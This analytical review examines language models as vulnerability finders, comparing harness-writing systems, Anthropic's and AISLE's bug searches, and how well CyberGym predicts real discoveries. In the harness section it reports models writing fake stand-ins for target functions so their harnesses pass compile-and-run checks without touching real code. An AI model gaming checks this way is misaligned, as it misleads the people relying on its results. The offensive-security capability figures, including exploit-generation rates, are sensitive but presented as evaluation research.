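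*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) found that 81.1% of 1,068 OSS-Fuzz harnesses don't check whether the library's output is correct. Even with more coverage, such a harness would miss a flaw like the one AISLE reported in OpenSSL's signing tool, which signed only part of a large file without crashing.

### The skills that harness writing needs

Writing a harness is close to what SWE-bench tests. The model reads unfamiliar code, writes code that compiles, runs it and fixes what goes wrong. Unlike Big Sleep in SQLite, it doesn't need a theory about a vulnerability, because the fuzzer constructs the input that causes the crash. But writing a harness also requires two things that an issue-fixing benchmark tests much less.

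OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses rules in its scaffold to choose which functions to test. Sheng and colleagues built QuartetFuzz, a harness-writing system that instead has a model suggest groups of functions and then ranks them by how many risky memory operations they lead to. They tested the model's choices with 40 prompts that described a feature without naming a function. Claude Opus 4.6's suggestions included the human experts' choice in 35 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in 32.

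The ranking strongly affects how many bugs are found. Sheng and colleagues wrote harnesses for the top five groups in each of 23 projects, and the top two groups accounted for 70% of the real bugs. On five projects they also tried the groups ranked sixth to tenth and found no new memory errors. Choosing what to test takes some security judgement, but part of the choice here relies on a simple score that a program calculates.

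The harness must also follow the library's rules, such as which functions to call first and which code releases each block of memory. Breaking these rules can cause a crash that looks like a real vulnerability. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the video library libaom that reserved memory for one image format but sometimes passed the library a different format setting. The sanitizer reported a memory error deep inside libaom, although the harness had caused it.

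Models write much better harnesses when they have information about these rules. When Lyu and colleagues told the model which calls and objects each function depended on, its harnesses covered an average of 4,585 branches (alternative paths through the code), compared with 2,248 without that information. All of the harnesses compiled in both conditions, so checking only whether they compiled would not have revealed the difference. Every developer who uses a library has to follow its interface's rules, so doing this is an ordinary programming skill. A SWE-bench patch probably tests it less because the surrounding code usually follows the rules already.

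Models can also pass the usual checks without testing the target function. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, found that models sometimes wrote a fake version of the function, so the harness compiled and ran but never touched the real code. With little information about the project, DeepSeek V3.2 passed the checks on 61 of 85 functions, but 24 of those harnesses used fake functions. An automatic benchmark that didn't check for this would have overstated the model's success by nearly two-thirds.

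### False crashes in later systems

Rates of false crashes vary greatly between systems, partly because researchers measure them at different stages. Yang and colleagues generated 1,854 harnesses for 11 projects and fuzzed each one for an hour. They found 15 real bugs, 11 of which maintainers had fixed. They also found 43 false crashes, about three-quarters of the total. Many of the false crashes came from harnesses that called a library's internal functions in a state the library would never allow.

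Sheng and colleagues' 115 harnesses produced 81 crashes. The system traced 44 of these (54%) to faults in the harnesses, which it repaired before anyone sent a report. The remaining 37, plus five found later with better starting inputs, went to maintainers, who fixed or confirmed 29, rejected two and had not yet decided on 11. The researchers give a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 undecided reports as real. Among the 31 reports with a decision, the rate is 6.5%. Only three of the bugs had received CVEs.

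A system's measured accuracy can also differ greatly between its developers' tests and another team's. Sheng and colleagues cite the developers of PromeFuzz, another harness-writing system, as finding that 89.7% of the crashes it reported after filtering by a model were real. When Lyu and colleagues ran PromeFuzz, it attributed 316 crashes to bugs in the library, and only one of those attributions was correct. The two tests used different models, which may explain part of the gap, but neither figure is reliable as a general error rate for PromeFuzz.

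Google's own team has also worked on reducing false crashes. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses models to work out a function's requirements before writing the harness. After a crash, models examine the function's callers to judge whether a real program could cause it. This should spare maintainers many bad reports, though a strict version of the check could also discard flaws like CVE-2024-9143, which hardly any application can trigger.

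False reports also affect whether maintainers cooperate. When Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about using AI-written harnesses, 58% never replied and 10% refused. The main worry was false reports, which earlier automated tools had produced in large numbers.

### A fair baseline for the yield

In OSS-Fuzz-Gen, the model writes the test harnesses and the fuzzing service searches for inputs that trigger bugs, whereas in CyberGym the agent has to construct the triggering input itself. More computing time can increase the number of bugs OSS-Fuzz-Gen finds even if the model and its harnesses stay the same, so its bug count can't be compared directly with a count of bugs for which an agent built every input.

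A fair baseline would run the existing human-written harnesses on the same version of the code, with the same computing time, sanitizers and starting inputs. Bugs that only the model-written harnesses find are then unlikely to come from extra fuzzing alone.

Lyu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 20 C and C++ libraries. They gave each system 24 hours to run and another 24 hours of fuzzing, and repeated the experiment five times. All the systems that needed a language model used DeepSeek V3.2. FuzzAgent is the researchers' own system.

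| Source of harnesses | Branches covered | Crashes blamed on the library | Real bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses | 123,792 | Not given | 0 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 61,678 | Not given | 0 |
| PromptFuzz | 103,686 | 89 | 5 |
| PromeFuzz | 93,507 | 316 | 1 |
| ProteusFuzz | 95,702 | 439 | 4 |
| FuzzAgent | 184,840 | 128 | 102 |

PromptFuzz, PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz couldn't handle all 20 libraries, which lowers their totals. Maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of FuzzAgent's 102 bugs, and 62 of the 102 were in just three libraries.

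This is good evidence that new harnesses can find bugs that running the old ones for longer would not. It doesn't show that people write bad harnesses. The OSS-Fuzz harnesses had already been running for years, and developers had fixed the bugs they found, so one would expect another day or two of fuzzing to find no new bugs. OSS-Fuzz-Gen had a milder version of the same disadvantage, because the 20 libraries include OpenSSL, SQLite and cJSON, where it had found bugs before.

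Branch coverage can be a poor predictor of how many bugs a harness finds. On OpenSSL, the existing harnesses covered 35,983 branches and found no bugs, while FuzzAgent covered 18,374 and found six. In code this heavily fuzzed, whether a harness tests something new probably matters more than how many branches it covers.

The compared systems also differed in how much human work they needed, which bug counts don't measure. FuzzAgent needed no manual setup, but people spent an average of five hours preparing each library that was new to OSS-Fuzz-Gen and 12 hours for each one new to PromeFuzz.

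Sheng and colleagues tested harness-writing skill more directly. They took 100 human-written harnesses and had three systems each write a new harness for the same functions. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every harness was run ten times for ten minutes each. QuartetFuzz's harnesses covered 17.7% of the code on average, the same as the human-written ones, while OSS-Fuzz-Gen's covered 10.8%. Only 64 of OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses worked, compared with 96 of QuartetFuzz's. Memorization may have helped the model, since *How Effective Are They?* had warned that OSS-Fuzz harnesses could be in training data.

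That test measured coverage rather than bugs, and the researchers had deliberately chosen human-written harnesses that didn't crash. Comparing how many bugs each kind of harness finds would require giving people and models the same untested functions and fuzzing both sets of new harnesses for the same time. If the people's harnesses found 20 confirmed bugs and the models' found 22, most of the gain would come from testing previously untested code, and the models' main contribution would be to reduce the effort involved.

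## Changing the model or the surrounding system

A stronger model or a better scaffold can increase the number of bugs a system finds. To separate the two effects, researchers hold one fixed and change the other. Project Zero did this with its Naptime scaffold, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

When a scaffold's benefit depends on the model inside it, we can't assign either one a fixed share of the credit. Suppose two models search the same code in two different scaffolds, on the same budget. The numbers in this example are invented.

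| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 2 bugs | 6 bugs |
| Stronger model | 10 bugs | 30 bugs |

The stronger model finds 8 more bugs in the simple scaffold and 24 more in the elaborate one. A company that upgraded both would go from 2 bugs to 30, and could credit the model with 8 or 24 of the extra 28, depending on which upgrade it counted first. Ratios work better here, since the stronger model multiplies the total by five in either scaffold and the elaborate scaffold multiplies it by three with either model. Real results may be less regular, so a proper comparison needs bug counts for all four combinations of model and scaffold, but published discoveries usually include only one.

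### Three models and one kernel bug

The security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes a small experiment of this kind in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He tested ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He had already found a use-after-free vulnerability there by hand, meaning that the program keeps using memory it has released.

Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the bug and asked it to look for use-after-free errors. He did this 100 times, then tried two other models. He also gave o3 about 12,000 lines covering all the commands that ksmbd accepts. The models couldn't open other files or run anything.

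| Model | Lines of code supplied | Runs that found the known bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 of 100 |

The gap between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 8 and 0 probably isn't. The extra code seems to have made the bug much harder for o3 to find.

Repeated runs can make up for a low success rate, but the model has to read more text. If each run finds the bug with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 8% per run, 28 runs give a 90% chance of success. At 1%, the same chance takes 230 runs, each with nearly four times as much text, so the model reads about 30 times as much in total. The 1% comes from a single success, so these figures are rough.

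But the larger selection also contained more bugs to find. In one of the 12,000-line runs, o3 reported a similar error in the code that logs users off, which the smaller selection had left out. Heelan hadn't known about the error, and it became CVE-2025-37899.

Heelan used no scaffolding software, but he did by hand much of what a scaffold does. He chose the target, named the type of bug, selected the code, and explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker could control. He also had to recognise the new bug among the false reports, and he put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

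### Anthropic's case for general ability

Anthropic argues that models get better at finding vulnerabilities as their general coding and reasoning improve. Its evidence comes from searches in which the scaffold contained little security knowledge.

For the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put the model in a virtual machine with current versions of open-source projects. They gave it ordinary programming utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. They report more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities from a search that focused on memory corruption, which is relatively easy to verify. The model removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers then checked each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of findings grew.

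How the model found some of these bugs supports Anthropic's view. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, it tried fuzzing and then reading the code, both without success. It then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix and looked for other places that needed the same fix. Big Sleep's SQLite discovery also started from a past change, but people had supplied that change. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, the model recognised that the compression method can sometimes make data larger, which its developers had assumed wouldn't happen. Recognising this takes knowledge of an algorithm that many programmers learn, but little security-specific knowledge.

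Anthropic next tried Firefox because its previous model was close to solving all of CyberGym and it wanted a harder test, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of old Firefox vulnerabilities, but it might have seen those in training, so the researchers had it search the current version. After twenty minutes, the model reported its first use-after-free bug, which three Anthropic researchers validated.

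Over two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic later wrote that all 112 reports described real bugs, so the model was much more reliable at identifying bugs than at judging their security relevance, as with Mythos and curl.

The Firefox search relied on one important piece of scaffolding, a "task verifier", which is a trusted tool that checks whether Claude's output has achieved the goal. Ben Asher and colleagues say Claude works best with such a tool, and that task verifiers helped it find these vulnerabilities. For memory errors, a sanitizer can serve as the verifier.

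For Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the whole procedure:

1. The model rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs.
2. Many copies of the model work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each runs in Claude Code, inside a container with the program, its source code and no internet access. The prompt amounts to a request to find a vulnerability, with a different file for each copy to focus on.
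3. Each copy reads code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and reports either a bug with a demonstration or no bug.
4. Another copy reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting.
5. Professional security contractors check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

| Search | Effort | Cost | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 on open-source projects | Not given | Not given | More than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities |
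| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Nearly 6,000 files in two weeks | Not given | 22 vulnerabilities |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw and several others |

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of all thousand runs is a fairer figure. They don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

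Mythos Preview's developers write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the gains to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training on security. Ordinary training on code includes many security fixes, and a set of coding exercises could include some about security even if nobody set out to train a bug finder. Even if the claim is entirely right, a model can pick up security knowledge as part of a general improvement, and a coding benchmark could miss it.

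The best evidence for the model's own contribution comes from a test that Anthropic regularly runs on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. A model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 produced around 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, where the attacker takes full control of what the program does next. If Anthropic kept the scaffold the same, changing the model a little more than doubled the number of crashes at levels 1 and 2.

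Changing the model from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview had a much larger effect on exploitation than on discovery. Given the vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Much of what made Mythos remarkable was therefore its ability to exploit vulnerabilities rather than find them.

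### What people outside Anthropic confirmed

Firefox's developers provide the best outside confirmation. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's staff had to fix every one, so they had good reason not to count false positives. But the high ratings usually reflect the type of crash, because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to see what an attacker could do.

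These bugs also show how misleading CVE counts can be. Mozilla gives shared CVE IDs to bugs it finds internally. All 271 fall under three IDs, along with 45 other bugs, so a census that counted IDs would record at most three discoveries.

Mozilla credits both the model and the scaffold. In its early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it and produced too many false positives to be practical. After Anthropic's first reports in February 2026, Mozilla built a scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing system so that a model could write and run test cases. Engineers tuned the prompts and logic with Opus 4.6 and ran many copies in parallel. They also connected the search to Mozilla's systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and shipping fixes. Once this worked, replacing the model was trivial, and Mozilla found that better models improved the whole process.

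Mozilla's figures for April give some idea of the results by model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Besides the 271, these included about 37 that the same pipeline had found with Mythos Preview but that Mozilla fixed in other releases, and about 37 that the pipeline had found with other models. The totals are roughly 308 for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the model, because Mozilla doesn't give the number of runs each model had, and it was expanding and improving the pipeline throughout. If Mythos Preview had five times as many runs, most of the gap could disappear.

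The findings in other projects have had less public scrutiny. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By the time of a later Anthropic update, outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. These are still good results for an automated search, and much better than the reports most maintainers had been receiving in 2025.

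Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, accepts that the model finds many vulnerabilities, but he thinks there is "something fishy" about the data because developers had patched almost none of those vulnerabilities. He also objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic says that checking and disclosure take time. It has published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that readers can later confirm it already had them. A fingerprint doesn't prove that a report's claims are correct, but for Firefox, at least, fixes exist.

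### AISLE's case for the system

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's chief scientist Stanislav Fort, draws a different conclusion from the Mythos discoveries and argues that the advantage in this field lies in the system, not the model. A search involves several jobs, including choosing code to examine, recognising flaws and rejecting false alarms, and Fort thinks many of them don't need the most capable models. He points out that Anthropic's own scaffold ranks files, checks crashes with a sanitizer and validates reports. AISLE has used many models and says it got its best results with ones that weren't Anthropic's.

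To test the argument, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the code behind two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could let an attacker take over a machine. All eight models, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted this flaw when given the faulty function and a note on where its data came from. Results varied much more on the other flaw, in OpenBSD. One model explained it completely, but Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, declared the OpenBSD code robust.

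Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would do in an autonomous search, because they didn't have to find the function and some prompts contained hints about what to consider.

A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested seven models on both versions, with up to three runs each. They flagged the faulty code in all 20 runs, but recognised that the repaired code was safe in only 6 of 19 runs. Three of the models reported a vulnerability in both versions in every run, so their answers did not indicate whether the bug was present.

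False positives matter much more in a whole codebase, where nearly all the code is free of bugs. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model flags all ten along with 5% of the rest. Someone then has to find the ten real bugs among about 510 reports.

Fort proposes that the scaffold do the filtering. *System Over Model*, a follow-up post by Fort, describes nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that sends each file to an inexpensive model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, then looks for bugs using a prompt that includes examples of common memory errors. In several rounds of review, the model can then search the rest of the code for evidence against a finding, but the scanner never runs the program.

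GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that had failed on the repaired function, now judged the repaired code correctly in all three runs. It found the original flaw in two of three runs, whereas before it had found it every time. The input changed along with the scaffold, because the scanner gave the model a 1,653-line file instead of one function. Still, the result is a good sign that repeated review can prevent some of a small model's false alarms, though it also causes the model to miss a few real bugs.

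Fort then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. His team examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team was still investigating a memory error that appeared to be about 26 years old. All the model use that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

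So a small model can find real bugs without being told which file to look in, but how well it does this is harder to judge. Fort doesn't identify the coding assistants, which may have used much stronger models, and the $100 figure excludes people's time. He also admits that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of AISLE's 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. AISLE's commercial system presumably does a lot that nano-analyzer doesn't.

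In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar also tried the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both seemed to miss the showcase flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result. One scan with a model this small is weak evidence either way.

AISLE also compares its commercial system directly with Mythos, counting three FreeBSD CVEs for each from about the same period in spring 2026. With totals this small and no figures for either side's effort, one system could still be much more efficient than the other.

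### HoF-Bench: ten models in one scaffold

HoF-Bench tests AISLE's argument on a larger scale. Simecek and colleagues took 95 CVEs credited to AISLE's systems, from eight projects including OpenSSL, curl and the medical records program OpenEMR. They pinned each project to one vulnerable version and checked whether ten inexpensive models could rediscover the flaws.

For each CVE, the scanner has access to the whole codebase but analyses only one to seven named files, always including the main vulnerable one. These files total a median of 911 lines. The model gets no description of the flaw. The scaffold resembles nano-analyzer, with an optional briefing, a search for bugs, three rounds of review and a final decision by an arbiter. Another model, GPT-5.6 terra, then compares the surviving findings with the CVE record. A finding counts only if it identifies the same code, cause, attack conditions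 and impact as the record.

Each model made four passes over every CVE with the briefing and four without, for 7,600 runs in total. The table counts a CVE as rediscovered if any of four passes found it. The price is per million input tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Model | Input price | Found with briefing | Found without briefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 luna | $1.00 | 65 | 65 |
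| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.09 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | $0.14 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $0.03 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | 38 | 36 |

With the scaffold fixed, results ranged from 38 to 65 depending on the model. Price was a poor predictor of the result. DeepSeek V4 Flash came second at $0.09, while the first- and third-place models cost $1.00 and $0.75.

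The two parts of the scaffold that Simecek and colleagues varied made much less difference. Adding the briefing raised successes from 493 to 514 out of 950 combinations of model and CVE, a gain small enough to be chance. It also produced about 25% more findings to review. Replacing a single review with the full three rounds and arbiter raised successes from 974 to 1,007 out of 1,900. These results are some evidence against the claim that the system matters more than the model. But every run included the named files, the prompts and at least one review, so the scaffold's total contribution is unknown.

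Repetition made more difference. Four passes found 12 to 20 more CVEs per model than one pass. Mixing models helped further, as one pass from each of the four leading models would find 68 CVEs on average, slightly more than four passes of the best model. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

Difficulty depended heavily on the programming language. These figures are for four passes with the briefing.

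| Language | CVEs | Median model found | Best model found | No model found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The mix of flaws explains only part of this. Login and permission flaws occur in all three languages, but an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each one in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C the evidence for a flaw often lies outside the files the model sees, though they call this speculation. Anthropic's searches concentrated on C and C++, so they mostly covered the kind of code on which inexpensive models do worst.

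To separate the strength of a model from the difficulty of a bug, Simecek and colleagues also fitted a statistical model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *θ* − *δ*

Here *p* is the probability that one pass finds the CVE, *θ* is the strength of the scanner with a given language model, *δ* is the difficulty of the CVE, and *α* sets the average. If an average scanner has a 50% chance of finding an average CVE, a scanner with *θ* higher by 1 has a 73% chance. *θ* describes the model and scaffold together, so it could change if the same model were used in another scaffold.

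The fit also showed that repeated passes resemble each other more than independent attempts would, so a model that has missed a bug three times is likely to miss it a fourth time, and more passes bring diminishing returns. This limits how far repetition can replace ability. Repetition works if a model finds a bug in 1% of runs, as o3 did with Heelan's longer selection, but not if the chance is zero. The ten models missed ten of the 95 CVEs in all 80 passes.

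### Why rediscovery is easier than a search

HoF-Bench supports the fairly narrow claim that inexpensive models can recognise many real vulnerabilities when given the right files. Simecek and colleagues call the file list "a substantial localization oracle", and it removes the work of finding those files, which Glazunov and Brand had considered so important. In the FreeBSD kernel, the same hint would narrow the search from about 35,000 files to a handful.

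The benchmark also measures only recall, the share of known bugs that a model finds. With the briefing, a model reported about four distinct findings for each CVE it rediscovered. The others may be false alarms or real bugs that nobody had checked. Every task contains a known vulnerability, so the results don't show how many findings the scanner would produce in files without one. The FreeBSD scan is somewhat encouraging because it produced hundreds of findings in 35,000 files, which is a manageable number, but Fort's team reviewed only the top few dozen.

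The choice of bugs probably favours the models as well. AISLE's own AI systems found every CVE, and the test scaffold is related to AISLE's other work, though simpler. Suppose a project has 100 vulnerabilities and AISLE's analyzer can find 30 of them. A small model that rediscovers 20 of those 30 scores 67%, but it has found only 20% of the project's vulnerabilities. It might also find some of the 70 that AISLE missed, but the benchmark wouldn't count them.

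Some of the models may have seen the CVEs in training, since the records are public. The automated judge comes from the same company as five of the ten models, and nobody has checked its decisions by hand. The researchers disclose AISLE's commercial interest and have published the data so others can audit it.

Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest because it sells access to models, and its accounts compare its own models in its own scaffold. AISLE sells a system that can use many models, and HoF-Bench excludes the most capable ones from the search. Neither company's evidence covers the comparison they disagree about. Testing it would require running Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 nano over one entire codebase, each in both Anthropic's scaffold and nano-analyzer, with the same budget and the same people checking the findings.

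## Whether benchmark scores predict discoveries

The CyberGym paper reports the most direct published test of whether benchmark scores predict discoveries. Wang and colleagues scored eleven models on reproducing known vulnerabilities, then had two of them search current software for unknown ones.

### CyberGym's test on 431 current projects

All eleven models ran in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, with up to 100 steps per task. To save money, the researchers switched off extended reasoning (the text a model writes to itself before it acts) in most models. They ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting.

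| Model | Type | Vulnerabilities reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | General | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.6% |
| o4-mini | General | 2.5% |
| R2E-Gym-32B | Tuned for SWE-bench | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | General | 1.9% |
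| OpenHands-LM-32B | Tuned for SWE-bench | 1.7% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | Tuned for SWE-bench | 0.1% |

Four of the models were then run with more reasoning on a random subset of 300 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose only from 17.7% to 19.3%, but GPT-5's rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, the best result in the paper.

For the field test, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning. Each model searched the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which contained 1,748 executables. The agent received the code with no description of a bug and had to produce inputs that crashed a program. The researchers then reviewed the crashes by hand and counted the distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

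| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym score | 9.4% of 1,507 tasks | 22.0% of 300 tasks |
| Crashes in current software | 16 | 56 |
| Confirmed zero-days | 7 | 22 |
| Zero-days the other model missed | 3 | 18 |

Together, the two models found 25 distinct zero-days, four of which both found. The higher-scoring model found about three times as many as the other, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities".

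The two scores come from different sets of tasks, but this probably matters little because GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored almost the same on the subset as on the full benchmark. The margin of error on 300 tasks is about five points either way, much less than the 12.6-point gap between the two models.

The difference in zero-days is also unlikely to be luck. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were equally good, each of the 21 bugs that only one of them found would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur only about once in 670 tries. This calculation assumes the bugs are independent, but some may not be, because a model that learns to handle one project's file format can find several bugs in that project.

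There is good evidence that GPT-5 with high reasoning was better than GPT-4.1 at finding bugs in these projects. The evidence that CyberGym predicts discoveries is much weaker, because it comes from only two models. With two models, the correlation between score and yield can only be +1 or −1, and a benchmark unrelated to finding bugs would still rank them correctly half the time.

Running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the same 431 projects would have been a much harder test of whether CyberGym scores predict discoveries. In that setting GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1 on the benchmark, which predicts that it would find fewer than GPT-4.1's seven zero-days. If it had found more, the benchmark would have ranked the two wrongly. Wang and colleagues instead ran GPT-5 with high reasoning because that setting had the best score. They also don't report what each search cost. Longer reasoning produces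 more text, so GPT-5's lead of 22 zero-days to 7 could be smaller at equal cost.

### The benchmark didn't predict how many

GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym but found only seven new ones in 1,748 executables, or 0.4 per hundred. GPT-5 found 1.3 per hundred. These rates are not directly comparable with the benchmark scores, because a benchmark task comes with a description of the bug. Without the description, GPT-4.1 still triggered the target bug in 3.5% of CyberGym's tasks. At that rate, it would have crashed about 61 of the 1,748 executables, but it produced only 16 crashes.

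The main reason is probably that every CyberGym task contains a bug, while many of the current programs may have had no bugs left that a short search could find. Executables from the same project also share code, so the agents had fewer than 1,748 independent chances to find one.

A score also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of tasks where OSS-Fuzz's triggering input was under ten bytes, but on about 3 to 6% of those where it was 100 bytes or more. Tasks with these longer inputs make up about two-thirds of the benchmark. If they had made up one-third, GPT-4.1 would have scored much higher without being any better at finding bugs.

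There is little sign here that models scored higher by memorising bugs, which would be another reason for a score to overstate what they can do on new code. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the vulnerabilities disclosed before its training data ended and 5.6% of those disclosed later, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did slightly better on the later ones.

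The zero-days also differed in type from the benchmark's bugs. Wang and colleagues describe 34 zero-days, the 25 from the search and nine that agents triggered by accident while trying to reproduce other bugs. Thirteen were null pointer dereferences, in which the program tries to use a memory address it never set. Eleven were stack overflows, in which it runs out of the memory reserved for function calls, often because the input is too deeply nested. Together these make up 71% of the zero-days. In the benchmark, null pointer dereferences account for eight of the 1,507 tasks, and none of the 28 listed crash types is a stack overflow of this sort.

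CyberGym ranked the two models correctly on bugs very unlike its own, which is somewhat encouraging. Whatever made GPT-5 better at reproducing buffer overflows seems to have also made it better at finding missing checks, which would fit a general improvement better than a specific security skill. But most bugs of these two types can only crash a program, so the test shows very little about whether the score predicts serious discoveries. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 bugs, and four had received CVEs.

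### Models tuned for SWE-bench

Three of the eleven models had been trained specifically to do well on SWE-bench inside OpenHands. They did well on SWE-bench, but none scored above 2.0% on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two benchmarks complement each other.

The result shows that narrow training on SWE-bench tasks did not carry over to CyberGym. SWE-bench tasks are edits to Python projects, while CyberGym tasks mostly involve C and C++ code and require the model to produce an input file, often in a binary format. A model can get better at turning an issue report into a Python patch without learning how an image file must be laid out to reach a certain function.

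General coding ability may still matter on CyberGym. The tuned models have 32 billion parameters each, and most of the general models that beat them are probably far larger. The fairest comparison in the table is with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general open-weight model that has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. It scored 1.9%, about the same as two of the tuned models. Size and general training could therefore explain most of the gap between the tuned models and Claude Sonnet 4.

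Wang and colleagues also describe how several models failed on one image-processing task. SWE-Gym-32B tried to read a file from the wrong path, which is an ordinary coding mistake, so a lack of security skill doesn't explain all of its failures. The other two tuned models and Qwen3 kept generating malformed files that didn't trigger the bug. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the main comparison, failed the same task.

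Researchers would have to run each 32-billion-parameter model on CyberGym before and after the tuning to measure its effect. A rise from 0.5% to 2% would mean that SWE-bench training helps a little with security, and a fall from 4% to 2% would mean that it hurts. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for security training, using versions of the same starting model. It tests them on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and finds that success depends heavily on how developers trained the model after its initial training.

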